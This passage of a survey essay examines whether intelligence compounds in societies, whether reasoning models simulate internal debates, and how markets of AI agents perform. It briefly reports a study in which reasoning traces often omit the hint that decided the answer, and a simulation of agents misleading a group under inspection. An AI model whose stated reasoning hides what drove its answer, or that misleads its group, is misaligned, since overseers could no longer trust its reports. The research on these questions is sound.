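Yudkowsky's main reply is that the human brain hardly changed during all of this. People differ from each other far less than they differ from chimpanzees, so we can infer little about the limits of minds in general from the limits of the cleverest people. Every newborn has to learn everything from scratch, whereas copying a program also copies everything it has learned. He asks us to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who have only ordinary computers. Progress might then be only fifty times faster, he says, but that would still be an enormous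 change.

A part of a system that can't improve may hold back the rest, but human minds haven't stayed completely the same. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek found in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) that scores on intelligence tests rose by almost three points a decade over the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Researchers dispute how much of this rise is a real gain in intelligence.

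How much a better mind would help also depends on why research has become harder. Bloom and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors file their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams because there is more to learn. A mind that could be copied with its knowledge intact would avoid much of this problem. But a better mind would face the same difficulty if research takes more effort because the remaining improvements are physically harder to achieve or because experiments take a long time. The evidence suggests that both kinds of obstacle exist, and Ganguli and colleagues' 40% is one of the few attempts to quantify any part of the problem.

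Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero. People had built up knowledge of Go over many centuries, and in 2017 this program surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself. It shows that a machine can overtake a civilisation's accumulated knowledge in one field. But Go has simple rules, and a computer can simulate millions of games and know for certain who won each one. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effect on patients that way, so the example is much weaker evidence about what machines can do in medicine.

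Sebastian Benthall argues in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* that many organisations already have the skills to enhance their own intelligence, since they can raise money, buy computers, hire analysts and pay for AI research. One commenter objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns. Another replied that diminishing returns don't rule out exponential growth, and that humanity made its most extraordinary progress in centuries when returns were already diminishing. The findings on Moore's law support this reply.

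The post doesn't itself say how fast organisations improve. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the argument about pace, using Bostrom's idea that the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the system's resistance to being improved. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that resistance may rise as well. Suppose that intelligence I rises each year by

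(2I + 1) / (I + 2)

The numerator is the effort and the denominator is the resistance. The yearly gain is 1 when I is 1, 1.75 when I is 10 and 1.97 when I is 100, and it never exceeds 2. So intelligence eventually grows at an almost constant rate, as Chollet says civilisation does.

The result depends on the assumption that resistance rises as steeply as effort. If resistance rose only with the square root of intelligence, the yearly gain would keep increasing. Benthall supports his assumption with an analysis of prediction, which he considers a central part of intelligence. A system can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. Beyond that it needs better hardware or more data, which must come from outside. This limits a program that can only rewrite itself much more than it limits a society, which builds telescopes and microscopes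 and sends people out to observe. Benthall says that his argument isn't decisive, and that judging how hard it is for a system to get data requires knowing its surroundings.

### Whether institutions improve their own rules

Societies might also improve their intelligence by changing the rules under which people work. Evans and colleagues say that writing, law and bureaucracy helped make earlier leaps in intelligence possible, but an institution can be useful without getting better itself.

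Science has changed its own rules several times. For most of history, doctors judged treatments by experience, which can easily mislead them because many patients recover anyway. In 1948 the British Medical Research Council published a trial that randomly assigned 107 tuberculosis patients to be treated with or without the antibiotic streptomycin. Within six months, 4 of the 55 who received it had died, compared with 14 of the other 52. Because doctors hadn't chosen who got the drug, they couldn't have given it to the healthier patients. Randomised trials later became the standard way to test new medicines.

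Randomisation left another problem unsolved. A researcher who measures twenty outcomes will probably find that one of them improved by chance, and can then present it as the one that mattered. Around 2000, researchers in the United States began to register in advance which outcome a trial would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased Over Time* (2015). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But if registration explains much of it, many of the earlier reported benefits probably weren't real.

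Trial registration comes close to self-improvement. It makes each trial more informative without requiring more patients, it applies to new treatments, and it helps researchers find further mistakes. Whether science made this improvement by itself depends on where one draws the boundary of science. Scientists had identified the problem, and journal editors later refused to publish unregistered trials, but the American registry exists because Congress passed a law in 1997 that required one.

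Central banks have also learned from failure, though less reliably. In *Lombard Street* (1873), the journalist Walter Bagehot advised the Bank of England to lend freely during a panic to anyone with good security. The United States founded the Federal Reserve in 1913 partly to prevent panics, yet it did far too little as about 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed it for this in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). In 2002 Ben Bernanke, then one of its governors, told Friedman at his ninetieth birthday celebration that he was right and that "we won't do it again". Bernanke was in charge when the crisis of 2008 came. The Federal Reserve had failed to foresee it, but lent on an enormous scale, as Bagehot had advised 135 years earlier. Unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in 1933, though reforms such as deposit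 insurance also helped.

### How institutions decay

Rules can also get worse, often through additions that each seem reasonable at the time. Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, laws and specialists, and that each addition tends to bring less benefit than the last while continuing to use resources. Eventually the society may have no resources left for a new problem. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson gave a smaller example in 1955: between 1914 and 1928, the number of large warships in the Royal Navy fell from 62 to 20, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. More complicated ships may have needed more administration, but probably not enough to explain the whole increase.

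An institution can even lose a discovery it has written down. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different remedies to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice only in 1795, and the disease then almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s the navy switched to limes from the West Indies. Their juice contained far less vitamin C, but hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

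The effects of the mistake became clear in 1875, when a British expedition to the Arctic carried lime juice and still suffered badly from scurvy. Many doctors concluded that citrus fruit had never been the cure, and some blamed tainted meat instead. They had Lind's results and decades of naval records, but nobody knew why lemons worked, so nobody could tell that the limes were at fault. Men on Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition still got scurvy in 1902. In 1907, two researchers in Norway found that guinea pigs can get the disease, which gave scientists a quick way to test which foods prevent it.

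## Whether a single AI model contains a society

Much of the progress in medicine came from people checking each other's claims. A single AI model has no colleagues to check its work, but some researchers think it checks its own work by simulating a debate between colleagues. This idea draws on two older theories about human minds.

Minsky's *The Society of Mind* explains how a child stacks blocks using a mental process called Builder. Builder only switches on other processes, such as Add, which in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. None of them understands what a tower is. Processes also compete, and Builder may lose control to Wrecker, which knocks the tower down. These processes are far simpler than people and don't argue in sentences, so a mind could be a society in Minsky's sense and still think in one uninterrupted voice.

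Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. This would explain why people find faults more easily in other people's ideas than in their own. In David Moshman and Molly Geil's *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), students were given a logic puzzle in which they had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of the students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups.

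One person can get some of this benefit alone. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments, presented as someone else's. More than half of the people who didn't notice rejected their own argument. So a model might also reason better if it treated its last step as someone else's.

### Dialogue in written reasoning

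A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, claim that reasoning models do better than ordinary language models partly because a single copy of the model simulates an exchange between several perspectives in its trace, which they call a "society of thought". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied Minsky's idea to separate copies of a model that criticise each other's answers.

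Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative of each reasoning model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four conversational behaviours in every trace. The table shows how much more common each behaviour was in the reasoning models, in percentage points, after adjusting for trace length. A trace counts as showing a behaviour if the behaviour occurs more than once.

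| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | not listed | +29.3 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The adjustment for length matters because longer texts have room for more of everything, including questions. The missing figure is a problem for a theory about debate, although DeepSeek-R1's traces did contain more disagreement and other negative reactions, by 16 points. These behaviours were also more common on harder problems, and ordinary models of any size rarely showed them.

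Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and assigned each perspective a personality and a field of expertise. In a trace about rewording the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", it found seven, including one that proposed alternatives and one that tried to preserve the original meaning. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, gives averages read from a chart of about 2.9 perspectives per trace for reasoning models and 1.4 for ordinary ones.

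These findings are correlations. Training that rewards correct answers could make a model both more accurate and more conversational without the conversation causing the accuracy. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which conversational behaviour and social roles explain a little over 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. That figure holds only if they made the right assumptions about what causes what. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, claim much more than this result supports when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage.

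### Amplifying one feature

To test for causation, Kim and colleagues intervened inside a smaller model with 8 billion adjustable settings, which DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 32,768 features, they chose one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They then raised or lowered this feature's activity while the model wrote.

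The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 puzzles, accuracy was 27.1% without intervention. Amplifying the feature raised it to 54.8%, and suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8%. The next table compares these changes with the average changes in what the model wrote in each trace.

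| | Feature amplified | Feature suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +27.7 points | −3.3 points |
| Questions asked and answered | +2.2 | −0.8 |
| Shifts of perspective | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| Conflicts of perspective | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Checks of a result against the target | +5.8 | −2.3 |

The intervention clearly raised accuracy, but it is much less clear that debate caused the gain. Suppression removed more conflict than amplification added, and almost as many shifts of perspective as amplification added. Yet suppression lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, while amplification raised it by almost 28. Changes in the number of checks fit this imbalance somewhat better. A defender of the debate explanation could reply that the puzzles the model could already solve were the easy ones, which need no debate.

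The choice of feature also mattered a great deal. Kim and colleagues tried 300 random features associated with conversation and 300 that were not, and the conversational ones raised accuracy by only about 4 points more. So conversation in general seems to help a little, and most of the large gain comes from one carefully chosen feature. The accuracy figures also don't account for the length of the trace. In Countdown a model can easily check whether it has hit the target, so one that keeps trying for longer will solve more puzzles. An equal-compute comparison, in which the model writes the same amount in each condition, would show whether longer traces contributed to the gain.

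*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the experiment also can't rule out an unknown process inside the model that separately causes the dialogue and the better reasoning.

It is also unclear what such a feature represents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that are more active in reasoning than in other text. Depending on the model and the data, 45 to 90% of them also became active when a few words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", appeared in text without any reasoning. The researchers examined 248 of the remaining features more closely, and none reliably tracked reasoning. Their tests included the same 8-billion-parameter model but used a different set of features from another layer, so the results don't directly refute Kim and colleagues. But they make it plausible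 that the surprise feature mainly makes the model write words like "Oh!". If so, those words may prompt it to look again at what it has written, which would be useful but wouldn't require a second perspective.

### Training on dialogues and monologues

Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown. They rewarded it for correct answers and, slightly, for the right format, but never for dialogue. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and questions and conflicts became more frequent. By step 120 it was writing things like "Again no luck" and referring to itself as "we", which the researchers interpret as two simulated personas that recognise they are a group. But mathematicians also usually write "we", even when they work alone. The model rarely reconciled perspectives in these traces, so the approaches seem to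 have competed more than they combined.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the Qwen model on solved puzzles before starting the rewarded training. One version trained on dialogues between two, three or four personas, and the other on monologues that solved the same puzzles. After 40 steps of rewarded training, the dialogue version got 38% right and the monologue version got 28%. With another 3-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. According to the LessWrong commentary, the two Qwen versions ended up almost equally accurate, while the two Llama versions did not. So dialogue sped up learning in both models, but it may not have raised Qwen's final accuracy.

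This is the best evidence in the study, because the dialogues and monologues used the same puzzles and answers. However, the published examples differ in more than the number of voices. In the dialogue, the personas reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. The monologue goes straight to the solution and confirms it. The dialogues may therefore have taught the model to recover from a false start, which a monologue could also have taught. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues had already found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) that examples of checking and backtracking help a small model learn Countdown, even when the examples end in wrong answers.

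The model trained on dialogues was also faster at learning to tell true political headlines from false ones. But in this test the researchers compared it only with a model that had seen no examples, so training on monologues might have helped just as much.

### From the text of a debate to a society

Even if writing in the form of a dialogue does help, it doesn't follow that the model contains a society. Kim and colleagues decline to take sides on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Others are less careful. Evans and colleagues write of a society "debating inside every reasoning model", although the study examined the traces of two models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that to solve hard problems, language models must simulate a world that includes other perspectives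 or even other minds.

The scoring can't support such conclusions, because it counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, and a person solving a puzzle alone might say the same thing. Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's, but this shows only that both applied the same definition. The researchers also tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers were quite accurate. But every debate had at least two speakers. A better test would include recordings of one person thinking aloud, to see whether Gemini counts one perspective or several. The personality scores are weaker still, because the researchers validated them less rigorously than the other measures, according to the LessWrong commentary.

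Some evidence comes from inside a model, but it is hard to interpret. When Kim and colleagues amplified the surprise feature, a wider range of features linked to personality or expertise became active. However, their method classifies nearly two thirds of all features as linked to one or the other, so the wider range may only mean that the text became more varied. For DeepSeek-R1, they ran its traces through a small Llama model and recorded which of the Llama model's features became active. This describes the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote, not the processes that produced it.

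A trace may also give a false picture of those processes. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each time it takes in everything written so far. The trace can therefore influence the answer, much as notes on paper help someone do a long calculation. But the model doesn't have to reach its answer by the steps that the trace describes. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and examined the cases where the model used the hint. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of these cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. Since a trace can leave out what decided the answer, it may also contain a debate that had no effect on the answer.

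Extra writing can help a model even when the writing means nothing. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small models to write rows of dots before answering, and reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that the models could then solve problems they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. This suggests that a model can do useful work while it writes without describing that work in words. The models needed special training to do this, so the result doesn't show that ordinary traces are empty.

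### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

Even if a model simulates several people, they all draw on the same settings, called weights, and the same training, so their mistakes are an extreme case of correlated error. For example, if the model has learned from a faulty manual that a harbour is safe all year, the simulated captain, surveyor and sceptic will probably all believe it.

People who consult themselves have the same problem. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate facts about the world and then, without warning, to estimate them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, but it helped only about a tenth as much as averaging one guess with someone else's. When the two guesses were three weeks apart, it helped about a third as much as using someone else's guess.

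Shared weights are less of a problem when a task requires search more than knowledge. Solving a Countdown puzzle doesn't depend on pooling different facts, and an attempt that gets stuck may only need to restart with a different pair of numbers. A change of perspective might also bring up knowledge that the model has but didn't use at first, much like the facts that group members know but don't mention in a hidden-profile experiment.

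Separate members may still be better at producing variety. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites an experiment in which one AI agent that switched between personas did worse than several agents, and infers that real exchange matters more than persona labels. But exchange doesn't always help more than private self-checking. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), AI agents answered 4,900 exam questions, and a majority vote on their first answers was right 76.22% of the time. The figure rose to 77.35% after each agent reconsidered its answer alone. It was also 77.35% when the agents instead read each other's full reasoning, which used 57% more text.

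### Whether changes of course help

A society of thought should be most useful when one perspective corrects another. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such moments in more than a million reasoning traces, mostly from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a shift only if the model switched from one strategy to another, which happened in about 6% of traces. On mathematics problems, their smallest model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% of those without one.

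The gap shrinks to about 8 points in comparisons between traces for the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, since a model may shift because it has already gone wrong. But it counts against the idea that spontaneous changes of perspective explain much of these models' success. Kim and colleagues used a looser definition that includes any move to a different idea or approach, which probably explains why they found shifts much more common.

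d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tried telling their models to reconsider. They had the smallest model answer each mathematics problem, then answer it again with an added sentence saying that it needed to think again. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and spoiled about 23,500 right ones. This gain needed no personas, though it did need a second round of computation.

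It is uncertain whether any of this holds for stronger models. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested DeepSeek-R1, but their result for it is hard to rely on because they report that it changed strategy in at most 0.25% of traces in one place and about 5% in another. The experiments by Kim and colleagues that come closest to showing causation used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Their training run on Countdown suggests that the effect could fade with skill, since shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined as the model learned to reach the answer with fewer of them. A stronger model might therefore write a debate only on problems that are hard for it, and a monologue on the rest. Outsiders can't easily check this in many commercial models, because their developers publish only summaries of the traces.

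### Division of labour or self-checking

The simplest useful experiment would repeat the comparison of dialogue and monologue, using monologues of the same length as the dialogues and with the same false starts, doubts and corrections, but in one voice. If the model still learned faster from dialogues, the separate voices would have contributed something. If it learned equally fast from both, the benefit would come from self-checking.

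Researchers could also test whether a model relies on a trace's content or its conversational style. They would pause the model halfway through the trace, remove the questions, the exclamations and the "we" but keep every calculation and correction, then let the model continue. If accuracy stayed the same, the style would not be contributing to it.

Neither experiment would show whether different parts of the model do different jobs, which a real division of labour requires. DeepSeek-R1 has parts that engineers call experts, and it uses only a few of them at a time. But it selects them separately for each word or part of a word, so they don't correspond to members who each speak for a whole turn. QwQ-32B has no such experts, yet its traces showed a larger increase in dialogue.

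Neurologists face a similar problem with the brain, and they look for pairs of patients with opposite losses. Some patients with brain damage can understand speech but barely produce it, while others speak fluently but understand little, so the two abilities must depend at least partly on different parts of the brain. Researchers could test a model in the same way by switching off small groups of its internal features. If switching off one group ruined the model's ability to find mistakes but not to propose solutions, and switching off another did the reverse, the model would have a proposer and a checker that were at least partly separate. They would be more like Minsky's Builder and Wrecker than like two people in a debate, and the model might have them even when its trace reads as a monologue.

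## What societies of AI agents have achieved

Separate agents are easier to study than the voices in one model's trace, because researchers can add members, remove them or change how they interact, and measure the results. Some of the most ambitious experiments use markets, because nobody has to plan who does what.

### The Hayek machine

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a simulated market called the Hayek machine. Its traders were small programs, each with a condition and an action, such as "if the top block is red, pick it up". At each step, the programs whose condition held could bid for the right to act. The highest bidder bought this right from the program that had acted before it, took its action, and sold the right to the next program. The program that completed the task collected the reward. Programs that ran out of money disappeared, and successful ones produced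 altered copies of themselves.

Under Baum's rules, programs could not create money, and only the current owner of the problem could act on it. So a program could profit only by earning the reward or by leaving the problem in a state that the next program would pay more for. As in Hayek's account of prices, no trader had to understand the whole problem.

In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested this on puzzles in which a computer rearranges coloured blocks until one stack matches a target. Starting from random code, their economy learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. These puzzles suit short rules because they have a simple structure that repeats at every height. On a scrambled Rubik's cube, the economy got only about halfway to a solution.

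### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) replaced Baum's tiny programs with language models. All agents use the same model and differ only in their bid, the money they hold and their instructions, which specify when to wake up and what to do. At each step, the agents that wake up enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the house, and the last one receives the reward for the result.

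All agents also pay rent periodically. An agent whose money falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves. New agents are either altered copies of rich ones or corrected versions of failed ones, and a language model writes the changes. A newcomer bids slightly more than every rival at its first auction, so it wins and gets tested. Its bid never changes after that. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models choose their own bids, but fixed bids worked best. Baum had found that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

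Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier hold 9 coins each, and a right answer earns 8. The planner bids 2 when there is a new problem, the executor bids 4 when there is a plan, and the verifier bids 5 when there is a finished calculation.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change if the answer is right | Change if the answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | 2 to the house | 4 from the executor | +2 | +2 |
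| Executor | 4 to the planner | 5 from the verifier | +1 | +1 |
| Verifier | 5 to the executor | 8 or nothing | +3 | −5 |

The verifier bears the whole loss from a wrong answer, even if the plan was at fault. After two wrong answers in a row it has −1 coins and goes bankrupt. Its replacement may have stricter instructions and stay asleep when a calculation looks careless. The executor then pays 4 coins and receives nothing, so careless executors start going bankrupt. Their replacements may refuse to buy bad plans. The losses can thus reach the agent that causes the errors without anyone identifying it.

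Bids also come to reflect what a step is worth. If three answers in four are right, the verifier collects 6 coins per problem on average, so a verifier that bids 5 makes an average profit of 1. A copy that bids slightly more will take over its work, and later copies will bid even more, until bids get close to 6. A verifier that bids 7 loses money and eventually disappears.

### Results on five tasks

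Qi and colleagues restricted their agents. On mathematics problems, an agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. In financial research, each agent could use only one of four tools. Most of the rival systems had no such restrictions.

| Task and measure | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics, % right | 57.0 | 51.9 for a single agent |
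| Research on company filings, % right | 60.0 | 45.0 for a single agent, 50.0 for agents that debate |
| Open-ended scientific questions, % right | 8.5 on average, 20.0 at best | 1.8 on average, 5.0 at best for agents that learn from each other's experience |
| Arranging calculations on a chip, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a single agent, 80.2 for a specialised method without language models |
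| Program for moving data between data centres, cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 at best | 930 for a system that repeatedly rewrites a program |

The society did better on all five tasks, but some of the margins are very small. The financial test had only 20 questions, of which the society answered 12 correctly (60%) and the single agent 9. The scientific test also had 20, and the best result was 4 right answers against 1. On the chip task, the society repeatedly found an arrangement that engineers already know to be good, without being given it as a template. But the single agent's designs were only about 10% worse.

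The mathematics result needs the most caution because the 57.0% score comes from the best run. The score of the society built on the model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9% before training to 57.0% after it. But in comparing different settings of their system, Qi and colleagues list a mean of 43.9%, which is 8 points below the single agent's 51.9%.

It is unclear what this mean covers. If it covers separate societies, a typical one did worse than a single agent. If it covers successive tests during training, as it does for the scientific questions, a low mean is less worrying, because it includes early stages when the agents were still weak. The financial figures fit the second reading better. Their headline result is 60.0%, with a mean of 52.5% and a best of 65.0%, which would make sense if the society finished training slightly below its peak. Either way, 57.0% is the highest of several results,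 and reporting the highest tends to overstate a system's performance, while 51.9% is one officially reported figure for the model. With another model, Gemma-2-9B, the society reached 45.1% and the single agent 44.3%, nearly a tie.

The two sides also used different amounts of computation. Every agent calls the language model just to decide whether to wake up. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes societies of 10 to 17 agents, so a society may call the model a dozen times before any agent acts. A single agent could use that computation to attempt each problem several times and choose its most common answer. According to John, the researchers still plan to compare three uses of the same amount of computation: training a stronger model, giving one model more computation per problem, and dividing the work among more agents.

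### How much the market adds

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The full society averaged 52.5% on the financial questions. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without altered copies of rich agents, and to 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. The auction added less than one right answer in a test of 20. Most of the gain came from rewriting the agents' instructions, though money still helped determine which agents to copy and which to correct.

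Something similar happened with the scientific questions. Descendants of one executor handled nine of the eleven successful training episodes. Over five generations, the lineage's instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result into the original equations. As the executor took over some of the checks that a verifier used to do, the society often needed fewer roles to answer a question.

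A sceptic could conclude that the economy mainly served to produce one good set of instructions. Researchers could test this by giving the final instructions to a single agent and measuring how much of the gain remains. However, one experiment favours specialists. Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to the financial society. Its copies multiplied briefly and then dwindled to a single agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each.

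### Agents that learn what to bid

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object that the agents in Economy of Minds "are not economic actors", because they do not adjust their behaviour to earn more. In the rival system from Google DeepMind, each agent has a small network that uses wins, losses and costs to learn how much to bid. An agent that always bids what a task is worth to it makes no profit, so it learns to bid somewhat less.

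This only works if there is competition. In one simulation, translators earned a dollar for turning a French text into Korean, and the cheapest route went through Spanish and English. When each pair of languages had only one translator, that translator learned to bid almost nothing. The translators earlier in the chain then couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, and the market collapsed. With two translators per pair, whose costs differed slightly, the market recovered under two of the four learning methods. With four translators per pair, it recovered under all of them.

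In a more realistic test, agents with access to different collections of documents competed to supply material for answering a question. The costs below are in US cents per question.

| System | Right answers | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent on a small model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Market of agents on the same small model | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Single agent on a larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |

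The market did far better than the single agent, but it cost three times as much, and its agents had learned from many earlier questions of the same kind. It did almost as well as the larger model at about a tenth of the cost. When the agents learned to bid by a different method, the market got only 40.0% right, fewer than the single agent. The system also wasn't fully decentralised, because a central language model rated how relevant each agent was to the question.

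On questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, the market got 85.0% right and the single agent 84.8%, but the market cost about eight times as much. The closest to a fair comparison is in mathematics, where the market got 74.8% right while refining 0.28 answers per problem, and a central coordinator got 72.6% right while refining 0.24. The market's gain is small, but it took a similar number of refinements and is probably not due to chance.

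### When more agents help or hurt

Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with groups across a much wider range of conditions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They gave both the same tools and token budget. Their 180 configurations covered four kinds of task, three families of language models and five arrangements: a single agent, independent agents, agents under a coordinator, agents that talk directly to each other, and a mixture of the last two.

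The results depended heavily on the task. In financial research, where agents can look up different things at the same time, groups with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, every kind of group scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. Splitting such a task saves no time, and the agents use part of their budget on messages. Using a group also tended to help little or lower the score when a single agent could solve at least about 45% of the tasks.

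The arrangement of the agents also mattered. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17 because nobody checked their work, while a coordinator kept this to about 4. The researchers correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations they had held back, so the pattern extends beyond the cases they had already seen. However, it comes from 2025 models. If the 45% threshold holds for newer models, some groups that help today will hurt performance once a better model arrives, though people will then also try harder tasks.

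Groups can look much better when the amount of computation isn't fixed. Anthropic reported in *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) that a lead agent with several assistants beat a single agent by 90% on an internal research test, and that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a related test of finding information online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Most of the 90% could therefore come from the extra computation rather than from how the agents worked together. Groups may still be a sensible way to use that much computation, since one model can only take in a limited amount of text at a time.

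### When rules beat a stronger model

The trouble may also lie in how information reaches the agents, and a larger model or more agents won't necessarily fix that. Han compares changing a group's rules with switching to a larger model. Han defines an institution as four rules that determine who may observe and report what, which reports count as evidence, how new evidence changes the shared record, and in what form the decision-maker receives that record. In a trial, these rules cover who testifies, what the judge admits, what goes on the record and how the case reaches the jury. Asking the same question more often or laying out the same facts more neatly doesn't count as an institution.

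One experiment resembles a hidden profile. Agents had to find the right answer among twelve, using sixteen cards that each held one clue, but every agent saw only a few cards. Under the experiment's rules, agents using an 8-billion-parameter model wrote down their clues. A program checked each note against the card, put the valid notes in a shared table, and passed the table to the model that answered. The small model with these rules was right 58 percentage points more often than a 70-billion-parameter model without them that used the same cards and the same number of calls.

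The gain depended on how many of the clue cards the agents held between them. A group of three agents got 26% right when each agent held two cards and 96% when each held four. A group of four that held all sixteen cards between them got 100%.

In another experiment, the errors were correlated because several reports repeated the same misleading clue, and voting and debate preserved the mistake. When a program checked each report against its source, the small model beat the large one by 68 points. In a related test, checking the content did 50 points better than checking only the format, so having a procedure was not enough. The gains are large, but Han designed each task around a known failure and each set of rules to fix that failure. The program also had a perfect source to check against, which few real institutions have.

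Checking also affects agents' incentives. In a simulation in which some agents gained by misleading the group, inspecting 10% of reports raised accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. Even the harshest penalties did not help if the inspectors couldn't tell whether a report was false. It is unclear how far this applies to current language models, because the two families Han tested reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions.

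Stronger models made some of the rules redundant. In three other tasks, which involved keeping a record up to date, sending questions to the right expert and dealing with agents that report strategically, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from working rules than from deliberately broken ones, because it could work out the same things from the raw reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro partly managed this, while DeepSeek V3.2 still benefited greatly from working rules. Each model had only ten trials per task. The comparison also left out the task with the scattered cards, where a stronger model has less of an advantage because it can't reason from a clue it never receives.

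Rules can make a decision harder. Han gave models the same evidence in two forms, and the models did about 7 points better with a plain ordered list of passages than with the institution's structured record.

### Agents that shop for people

Agents could also trade on behalf of people. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market at Microsoft. In its larger version, 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. A customer might want certain dishes from a Mexican restaurant with outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked questions, received offers and paid.

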